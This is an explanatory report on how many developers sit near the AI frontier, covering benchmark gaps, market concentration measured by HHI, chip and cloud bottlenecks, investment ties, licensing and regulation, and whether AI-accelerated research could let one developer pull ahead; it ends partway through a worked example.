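# Several AI Developers at the Frontier: What It Means for Buying, Licensing and Regulating AI

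## What does it mean for several developers to be near the frontier?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. For now, that means large models that write text and computer code, analyze documents and carry out long tasks. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or close to that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and there are others in the United States and China. The frontier is plural when several developers have models of similar top ability, so that a customer who loses access to one can switch to another. In a single-leader scenario, one developer or project is so far ahead that no other can replace it or act as a check on it.

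Researchers tend to define the frontier by comparison. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Other writers add the condition that the model might threaten public safety. Legislators want something they can measure, and they have mostly settled on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill is not law and was still waiting for a committee hearing in September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

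A definition based on comparison with the leading developers changes as the field advances, while a compute threshold stays fixed until someone revises it. The bill counts a company that crosses its compute threshold with a mediocre model as a frontier developer, but excludes one that matches the leaders with less computing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Comparison matters more for counting rivals, but it requires deciding how close to the leaders a developer has to be.

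### How near is near?

Benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, give the most direct answer. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the AI market, used a leaderboard on which people see two models' replies to the same request and vote for the better one. The ratings work as in chess. If model A's rating is Δ points above model B's, A's expected chance of winning a vote is

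1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

In November 2024, OpenAI's best model was rated 37 Elo points above Google DeepMind's, which gave it only a 55.3% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Its chance against the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, was 57.7%. Korinek and Vipra took this to mean that the leading models were close substitutes.

Such figures can make models seem closer in ability than they are. The original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, still had a rating of 1186 against the leader's 1340, and the same formula gives it about a 29% chance of beating a model eighteen months newer. An old model probably does well enough on many ordinary requests, so two models can look alike on those and still differ a great deal on hard work.

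Analysts also measure the gap by how many months a follower takes to match what the leader could already do. Much of this work looks at how far the best closed models are ahead of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. Epoch AI, an AI research organization, estimates the average lag at 3 months, or about 7 points, on its own capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, which pools 17 benchmarks, estimates 4–6 months where the test data are public and 8–10 months where they are private. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, gives 6–18 months.

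So estimates of roughly the same gap run from a few months to a year and a half. Some of the spread may arise because public test questions can leak into training data, which raises the scores of models trained on them. The gap in months also depends on the pace of progress. If the leaders speed up, a 7-point gap represents fewer months, although a customer comparing the two models would notice no change.

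A buyer mainly needs the other model to be good enough for the job at hand. Interconnects describes a market in which many users keep paying for the most intelligent model, but can save a lot of money once an open model can do a given task. Meanwhile, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. An insurer that sorts claims letters might have a dozen adequate suppliers while a security firm hunting for rare software flaws has only one.

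A definition of the frontier can also take price into account. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from an organization of mostly rich countries, uses the term "AI Economic Frontier" for the best performance available at each price. Eight developers were on this frontier, compared with two developers three years earlier. A developer with a middling but very cheap model can be on it and still be far from the top of a capability ranking.

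### One leader or several

The market has already gone from one clear leader to something like several developers near the frontier. In September 2023, when the first draft of Korinek and Vipra's study circulated, GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. That draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), predicted a highly concentrated market with few players, on the grounds that large models are expensive to create but cheap to reuse, so one model can serve many industries. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4, but OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue.

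GPT-4's lead was a mild case, since rivals closed it in little more than a year. In the full single-leader scenario, rivals cannot catch up. A self-reinforcing technical advantage might produce that scenario, and so might a government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. The government could in effect bar frontier training anywhere else by monopolizing the necessary computing power, without nationalizing the existing companies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a project that many states would set up together.

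Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, considers the most extreme case in its note *AGI and World Government*. If AI improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. The note also lists a much less dramatic possibility, in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

The number of model developers can overstate competition, because developers depend on other markets that are more concentrated. In 2024 the market for models was fiercely competitive, but Nvidia supplied chips to all the leading developers that Korinek and Vipra listed. Many developers and their customers also rely on data centers rented from cloud providers, three of which held 74% of the market in 2023, according to the OECD brief. Leading models are also concentrated geographically, with the overwhelming majority coming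 from the United States or China.

Suppose a bank in Brazil has contracts with four developers. Having four suppliers helps it negotiate on price, but doesn't protect it from disruptions that affect all of them. A chip shortage affects all four if they depend on the same chip designer, and a single US export rule can cut the bank off from all of them if they are American.

### Concentration and contestability

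Concentration is the degree to which a few firms or countries hold most of a market, an input or a capability. The usual measure for markets is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. As the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains, it approaches zero when there are many firms of similar size and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Take two invented markets, each with five firms:

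- Five firms with 20% each: 5 × 20² = 5 × 400 = **2,000**
- One firm with 80% and four with 5% each: 80² + 4 × 5² = 6,400 + 100 = **6,500**

Both markets have five firms, but the HHI of the lopsided market is more than three times that of the even one. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is five for the even market and about one and a half for the lopsided one.

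Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The guidelines continue to shape reviews, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Even the market of five equal firms exceeds that threshold, though a market of six, at 1,667, would not. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises it by 2*ab*, so a merger of two of the 20% firms would add 800 points. A merger of two of the 5% firms would add only 50, but the 80% firm would add 800 by buying one of them.

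All of this depends on how the market is defined. According to Korinek and Vipra, ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, had 30%. Together they contribute 39² + 30² = 2,421 points to the HHI if they are counted as two sellers, but 69² = 4,761 if they are counted by underlying model. Meta's open-weight model Llama contributed nothing because it earned no revenue, although a free alternative can hold down everyone else's prices. Where shares are hard to measure, the Department of Justice guideline lets the agencies count significant competitors instead, which will often be more workable for AI.

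The HHI measures concentration at one moment, not how secure the leaders are. A market is contestable when new or trailing firms can realistically displace the leaders, and the OECD brief calls this the critical issue. Contestability requires that customers can switch cheaply and that no firm can shut rivals out of something they need, such as chips or distribution. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in third place on the leaderboard within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra saw this as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, though very few can. But one credible challenger may be enough to deter an incumbent from raising prices, so a concentrated market can still be contestable. Five equal firms would have a lower HHI, but they might face no such threat if their customers were all tied into long exclusive contracts.

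### Two kinds of license

"Licensing" has two unrelated meanings in discussions of frontier AI. One is the customer license, which sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its model. It covers the price, the permitted uses, and whether the customer receives the model's weights (its trained parameters) or only a connection to the developer's servers. Meta, for instance, licensed Llama only to companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, a condition that Korinek and Vipra describe as a way to keep rival social networks from benefiting. A developer can also offer its most capable model only to chosen customers, a practice called selective access. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early use of GPT-4.

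A government license is permission that a developer must hold before it trains or releases certain models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a system in which only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. Access to the newest chips could also depend on taking part.

The FRONTIER Act would not go that far. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the government would license outside evaluators, and the very largest developers would have to retain one. Developers would not need a license to train a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

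Governments can also influence developers through procurement and oversight. In procurement, an agency writes its demands into a contract, which binds only a developer that wants the sale. Oversight applies whether or not a developer sells to the state, and includes duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits. The Trahan office summary describes a bill that would stop US states from imposing new oversight duties on frontier developers, but would still let them set rules for what their own agencies buy and use.

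### What the number of developers may change

A buyer who can switch to another developer has bargaining power. In 2024, by many accounts, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, and Korinek and Vipra compared the situation to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another until price falls to cost. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would lack the commercial incentive to sell better products to more people for less. Its designers could try to create that incentive by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, but this would be a policy choice, and easier to reverse than competition among separate developers. Even when there are several developers, a customer may lack bargaining power if it has built years of software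 around one model and would find it expensive to switch.

Rivalry may also lead developers to release sooner and test less because they fear losing their place. Researchers have built formal models of such races. Forethought raises some complications. Competitors have reason to scrutinize each other's systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible. Customers may pay for safer products if they can tell which ones are safer. Teams inside a single project can race each other, and a merger of all Western developers would still leave China as a competitor.

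Each additional developer near the frontier gives a regulator another set of models to examine and adds another security system that thieves might breach. But when there are several developers, the regulator can compare them, and people outside any one company have the expertise to notice its malpractice and a motive to expose it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, states participating in a unified international project could keep imposing restrictions as needed. The project might also become powerful relative to any one of those states.

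Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, concentration in this market would probably lead to an unprecedented accumulation of economic and political power. Having several developers would divide that power among them, and Forethought expects a single Western project to be more closely entangled with the US government than any one of several companies would be. How much difference this makes depends on how concentrated power would become even with several developers. Developers may be less independent of one another if they rely on the same government for contracts and the same supplier for chips.

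## How concentrated is frontier AI now?

In late 2026, three developers take turns leading in capability, and several others are a few months behind. Prices have fallen quickly, which suggests real competition for customers. The layers beneath the developers look less competitive. One company supplies most AI chips, another packages nearly all of them, and the big cloud companies own stakes in the developers they compete with. A figure for "concentration in AI" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which layer it covers.

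### Capability

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a closely watched ranking called the Intelligence Index. A model's score is a weighted average of its results on nine tests, with a quarter of the weight going to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

The lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed at least four times in the first eleven months of 2026, each time among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead of models from Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Google took the lead in February with 57 points, four more than Anthropic, according to the same outlet's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By summer Anthropic was first. *Claude Debuts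 Another Opus* lists 61 points for its Claude Opus 5, 60 for its Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September Artificial Analysis found Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53 on a revised version of the index. Google then regained the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon and lost it in November to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

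One month's ranking can be badly misleading about a developer. In early September Google's best model was in tenth place, and the company had not yet released its flagship, which was due in June. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) recounts that Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?". Ranked by developer instead of by model, Google was seventh on Artificial Analysis's list, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI. Within about two months, Google again belonged on a list of frontier developers.

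Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5 had 63 points when Artificial Analysis updated its ranking in early August, and 51 in September, after the firm had changed some of the tests. Only the gaps within one version mean much, and even those are hard to interpret. In one of the tests, AA-Briefcase, models do tasks from long business projects. Judges compare the results in pairs and also grade them against checklists. (The judges are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the firm mixes them to reduce any bias toward a judge's own family.) Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds

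0.15 × (100 / 2,000) = 0.0075,

which is three quarters of a point on the 100-point index. By the chess formula, a lead of 100 means winning about 64% of comparisons. A consulting firm that used models for this kind of work might well notice the difference, but it would barely affect the ranking.

The index also consists mainly of English text, and an average hides differences between jobs. GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate on a test of legal assignments, at about a sixth of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Although OpenAI chose which results to advertise, a law firm could reasonably disagree with the general ranking about which model is best. Most customers can't use some of the strongest models. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers.

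### How far open-weight models trail

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. It takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first publicly available closed model that matched it, and counts the days since that closed model became available.

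On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi was 93 days behind the frontier, measured from when an earlier Anthropic model had reached its level. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the estimate depends partly on its date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company that wants to run its own model but won't use a Chinese one is therefore about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

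Other estimates of the current lag are similar. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

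It is much less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Raschka's data show no steady trend: Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but on Raschka's measure that model was further behind than Llama 3.1 had been. The two analyses use different tests, and a few releases can strongly affect the results of either. It seems safe to say that the lag is months long, but too early to project when it will disappear.

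### Price and entry

The OECD brief has the best evidence on what customers get for their money. For each month, it scores the quality of text models available through the cloud, using a weighted index of common benchmarks, and records each model's price per token, the small unit of text by which developers bill. The price-performance frontier is the line through the cheapest model at each level of quality, and it moves as better or cheaper models appear.

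Take four invented models, each from a different developer:

| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10.00 | Yes |
| B | 50 | $2.00 | Yes |
| C | 45 | $4.00 | No: B is better and cheaper |
| D | 30 | $0.20 | Yes |

Three developers are on this frontier, though only one has a top model. Similarly, the rise from two developers to eight in three years does not mean that all eight have a top model.

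Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. A model usually stays on the frontier for only a few months.

Artificial Analysis draws a similar frontier using the cost of completing a task. In September 2026 only four developers were on it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI. The OECD's count of eight comes from an earlier date and a different set of tests. Part of the difference, though, is probably that models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a model that is cheap per token can be expensive per task.

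Near the top, choosing a slightly weaker model can save a lot of money. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower and cost $1.04, and Kimi K3 scored three points lower and cost $0.94.

Quality-adjusted prices for AI models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD. "Quality-adjusted" means that a better model at the same price counts as a price cut. At that rate, prices roughly halved every year. A customer's bill may still have risen, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price of a token falls by 80% but the job takes 20 times as many tokens, the job costs four times as much.

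The price data show that developers are competing hard now, but not which of them are making money or whether investors are covering losses in the hope that weaker rivals will give up. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few sellers dominate it, but acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

### Usage, releases and nationality

Without good market-share data, researchers use substitutes. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) calculates or collects HHIs for many layers of the AI supply chain. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. The last column gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same HHI.

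| What Akimitsu reports | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on one routing platform, by provider | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure, by provider | 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, by manufacturer | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier models released, by country | January–July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
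| Advanced chip packaging, by manufacturer | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The two indexes for frontier model releases, 490 and 5,539, differ because the higher one groups developers together, which raises the HHI just as a merger does. If ten equal developers were split evenly between two countries, the index would be 10 × 10² = 1,000 by developer and 2 × 50² = 5,000 by country. Customers could choose among ten sellers but would be exposed to the decisions of only two governments.

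The country figure for 2026 comes from only 23 models, so it is provisional. The full-year counts for 2025 are a better guide. Chinese organizations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American organizations 68. The two countries alone therefore contribute

(79/164)² + (68/164)² ≈ 0.404,

or about 4,040 points on the usual scale. That is still more than twice the threshold, so the finding that two countries dominate is solid even if the latest jump turns out to be noise.

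The developer figure is the weakest guide to market power. It counts every release equally, so a company with ten little-used models counts for ten times as much as a company with one very popular model. The list also includes 164 "frontier" models in a year, a much looser definition of the word than in the rankings above.

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. Its largest provider had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity, against 33% for American developers. But the data leave out people who pay OpenAI or Anthropic directly, and OpenRouter's customers can already switch easily between models, so they probably spread their use more widely than most. The figure also measures use rather than spending, so a cheap model can have a large share while earning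 very little. Measured by spending at the end of 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products alone contributed at least 2,421 points, about double OpenRouter's total for all providers. Nobody has published an equally good spending figure for 2026.

The three largest cloud providers had 63% of the market in 2025. This figure has a similar limitation. Akimitsu treats it as a proxy because it covers cloud revenue, not the computing capacity available for AI. The OECD's figure of 74% for 2023 comes from a different source, so the two figures together are not evidence of a decline.

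### Chips and the ties between suppliers

The layers that supply the model developers are much more concentrated. Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip, in 2023, according to the OECD. In more recent figures from Akimitsu's study, a single company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the broader category of chips built for AI. That company alone contributes 86² = 7,396 points to the index.

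Buying from a rival chip designer only partly reduces dependence on a few companies, because rival designers share suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If one of these suppliers fails, production can stop at competing designers at the same time.

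Akimitsu argues that for small inputs the danger is losing the supply, not paying more for it. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal used in chips, makes up a negligible share. If that share were 0.1%, doubling gallium's price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but without gallium the manufacturer can't make the chip at all. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Accelerators, by contrast, are a large part of a data center's cost, so a dominant chip designer can hurt developers just by raising prices.

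Electricity can be a bottleneck even if its supply isn't concentrated in a few firms. A typical new US power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid. That delay helps determine who can build the next large data center, but market shares don't reflect it.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) studied the connections between companies, starting from 36 model providers. They collected more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom. Of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one was partly wrong, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked.

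The best-connected 10% of companies had 80% of the ties. In computing and hardware, the most concentrated part of the network, they had 85.5%. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the most central companies overall. The map counts documented ties but ignores their size, so a multibillion-dollar chip contract can count the same as a modest marketing partnership. It also overrepresents companies that reporters write about. Cen and colleagues think concentration would probably be higher if they could weight the ties by revenue.

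The paper concludes that concentration is rising, and two of its three measures support this. Ties have become more unequal, and the top 10% have a growing share. The third measure, the reciprocal of the HHI, also rose, but this indicates falling concentration because a higher reciprocal means a lower HHI. The measures can disagree in this way in a growing industry if many small companies join while the group of major companies also gets larger. The conclusion that concentration is rising therefore depends on which measure is used.

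### Who owns whom

Some of these ties are ownership stakes, which makes it harder to count independent rivals. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to reports that Cen and colleagues collected, and also develops its own AI models. Amazon, which develops Ergo, agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. Google has also invested in Anthropic, even though the two companies have traded first place during the year.

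The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, examined these three partnerships in a January 2025 staff report. The investors had received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power, make it harder for the partners to switch clouds, and give the investors sensitive information about the developers' technology and business.

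Critics add that a company has less reason to beat a rival that it partly owns. If a cloud company owns 20% of a developer and wins business that would have earned the developer $100 million in profit, it forgoes its $20 million share of that profit. Economists can adjust the HHI for this. If a firm with a market share of *a* holds a passive stake β in another with a share of *b*, they add β*ab*. With market shares of 20% each and a 20% stake, that is 0.2 × 20 × 20 = 80 points, a tenth of what a full merger would add. A stake that comes with influence over the rival's decisions would matter more.

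Circular financing may also make rivalry look stronger than it is. If a chip company invests in a developer that spends the money on the company's chips, the sales look like demand from an independent customer but may disappear when the investment stops. Reports in February 2026 differed on how much Nvidia would invest in OpenAI. One described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive said was never a commitment, and another described a deal of about $20 billion.

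The same investments also help explain why there are several developers. Few companies can pay for frontier training out of their own revenue, and Amazon's money helped Anthropic compete with OpenAI, which Microsoft was backing. The partnerships can also change. By April 2026, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was no longer exclusive, although Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI also offers its models through Google's cloud. The critics are right that these companies are less independent than they appear, but there is little evidence so far that the investments have weakened competition between their models.

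The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sees little to worry about among the developers themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he called their rivalry "pretty ferocious" and pointed to the nearly weekly release of new models. He is concerned instead that monopolies in chips, energy or construction might squeeze the developers, or that a company might buy control of a chokepoint. Asked whether four or five major developers were enough, he declined to give a number.

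The rankings and price data support him on day-to-day rivalry, and Akimitsu's figures support him on where the bottlenecks are. But frequent releases are weak evidence about ownership, because a developer can release a model every week and still depend on a competitor for money and computing power.

Ferguson was also reassured by the apparently falling cost of building a competitive model. Yet the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Not all of that is for AI models. Both trends could also be real, because matching last year's best model may be getting cheaper while keeping up with this year's gets more expensive.

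## Will several developers stay near the frontier, or will one pull ahead?

Several developers will probably stay near the frontier as long as they can learn from one another's progress. High training costs favor large companies, but revenue has grown fast enough so far to support more than one of them. AI that speeds up AI research could let a single developer pull far ahead, especially if its rivals can't get the same speed-up.

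### Training costs and the size of the market

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training creates the general model and costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job, and the developer pays this much smaller cost once per job. Running the model for a customer is cheap by comparison. Developers therefore have economies of scale: their average cost falls as their sales rise. They also have economies of scope, because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, and a developer can reuse it when entering a new line of business.

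If fixed costs are high enough, a market has room for only a few sellers. Suppose customers pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $4 billion a year to stay at the frontier. At most ten developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while the market only doubles, there is room for six developers after one year, four after two years, two after three and one after four. The market is then a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If the market also triples every year, there is always room for ten.

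In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether training costs or revenue would grow faster. They cited estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra took $130 million of computing to train in 2023, and that such spending had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, training a frontier model would take about $3.8 billion of computing in 2026. Frontier companies' revenue has grown faster than that. Excluding Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026).

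This comparison is rough, since revenue isn't profit and the training estimates leave out salaries and trial runs. Even so, rising costs don't seem to have reduced the number of developers the market can support. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also reject the common analogy with railroads, which were expensive to build but cheap to run.

### Market tipping and learning from users

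A market tips when a small lead attracts customers who make the lead larger, until one seller has most of the market. Korinek and Vipra see a precedent in the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years because each hoped to be the one that survived. Most gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. AI developers may now be cutting prices in a similar attempt to outlast their rivals.

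Unlike users of those platforms, someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when another person signs up. People join a social network, for example, because their friends are on it. The closest equivalent in AI is a feedback loop in which a better model attracts more users, and the developer can use their conversations and ratings to improve it further.

Whether this feedback makes a lead grow depends on how quickly the advantage wears off. Suppose the leader's model is 10 points better than its rival's. Each month, feedback from the extra users adds 10% to the lead, while aging data takes away 20%. The lead shrinks by 10% a month and is below 3 points after a year. If feedback adds 30% instead, the lead grows by 10% a month and reaches 31 points after a year.

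Zhang and Zhang (2026) derive a more general version of this threshold in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. In their model, once learning from users sufficiently outpaces the decay of the data, evenly matched developers can't stay that way and one of them takes the market, even if nobody prices unfairly or blocks new entrants. Their simulations confirm that the mechanism works as the equations predict, but they don't show that real developers are above the threshold.

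There is some reason to think the advantage from user data is too small for one developer to pull ahead. Korinek and Vipra point out that user data is not the main source of improvement in these models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can favor the firm that is behind if each additional batch of data helps much less than the one before.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the leading developer also has to keep investing just to hold its position. Customers pay extra for an AI model because it is better than the alternatives, so a rival's release lowers the value of the leader's AI model even though it hasn't changed.

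### Chips, clouds and a possible bust

A company is vertically integrated if it also owns its suppliers or its route to customers. Google, for instance, designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains models on data from YouTube and builds them into its search engine and office software. A developer without such a parent has to rent computing, often from a company that sells a competing model. Korinek and Vipra warn that an integrated company could cut rivals off from computing, data or customers.

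Their main example in 2024 was OpenAI, which had to use Microsoft's cloud while Microsoft was developing its own models. They warned that Microsoft could use this dependence to strangle OpenAI, but OpenAI was still one of the leaders when the exclusive arrangement ended.

Integration can also lower prices. If a cloud company and a developer each add 30% to their costs, the customer pays 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 times the underlying cost. A merged company that added 30% only once would charge 1.3 times the cost.

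A financial bust would probably do more than integration alone to reduce the number of developers. In an interview for *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Vanderbilt University technology policy researcher Asad Ramzanali calls the industry's finances a "basic math problem." He compares a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5 trillion in investment by 2030 with AI revenue in the tens of billions. In Senate testimony, West (2026) cites a projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half that in cash. Ramzanali acknowledges that he could be wrong if businesses adopt AI quickly enough, and Todd's revenue figures give that possibility some support.

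If investors did pull back, developers that depend on outside money might be unable to pay for their next training run. The cloud companies could hold out longer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the cloud companies can withstand short-term losses and will profit from AI developers' growing need for computing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, compares the situation to a railroad bust and warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

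AI developers consolidated on a small scale in 2024. Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer that had struggled to keep up, and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

The potential buyers are also exposed to a bust. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. These paper gains would turn into losses if the developers' valuations fell. But Amazon and Google also have large businesses outside AI, so they would probably survive. A bust might well end with several cloud companies each owning a developer, in which case there would still be several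 developers at the frontier, but they would be less independent.

### How followers catch up

A follower can get much of what it needs from the leader. Leading developers once published their methods fairly freely, but Korinek and Vipra report that competition ended this after ChatGPT's release. Employees who change jobs still take knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and new entrants often pay a premium to hire from the leaders. Followers can also build on open-weight models.

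A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. Zhang and Zhang list distillation and theft of model weights as ways capability leaks out. A leader can make distillation harder by offering its best model to fewer customers, but it then loses sales.

Staying a year behind the frontier also costs much less than leading. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used in frontier training grew 4.1-fold a year while spending on it grew 3.09-fold, so the cost of a given amount of computing fell about 25% a year (3.09 / 4.1 ≈ 0.75). At those rates, a leader that spends $1 billion on training this year will spend about $3.1 billion next year, when a follower could repeat this year's run for about $750 million. The follower would pay about a quarter of what the leader pays, and less if training methods had improved in the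 meantime.

Copying helps a developer catch up but can't put it ahead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all retaken first place during 2026, so each must be finding improvements of its own. Copying probably does more for a second group of developers, by helping them stay only a few months behind the leaders.

OpenAI's early lead in sales doesn't seem to have secured the market for it either. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If that difference lasted long enough, though, Anthropic could come to dominate the market instead.

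### When AI speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra identify one mechanism that the old digital platforms lacked. AI models already do a good deal of programming, so a developer with better internal models can build the next ones faster. If the new models are better still, the developer's lead may keep growing.

A simple example shows what happens to a three-month lead. Levels measure progress in months at the old pace, so a model at level 12 is one year of ordinary progress better than a model at level 0. Developer A is at level 0 today, and developer B is at −3. A's models double its research speed when they reach level 0 and double it again at level 24. B may or may not get the same speedups when its own models reach those levels.

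| Months from now | A's level | B's level with the same help | B's level with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
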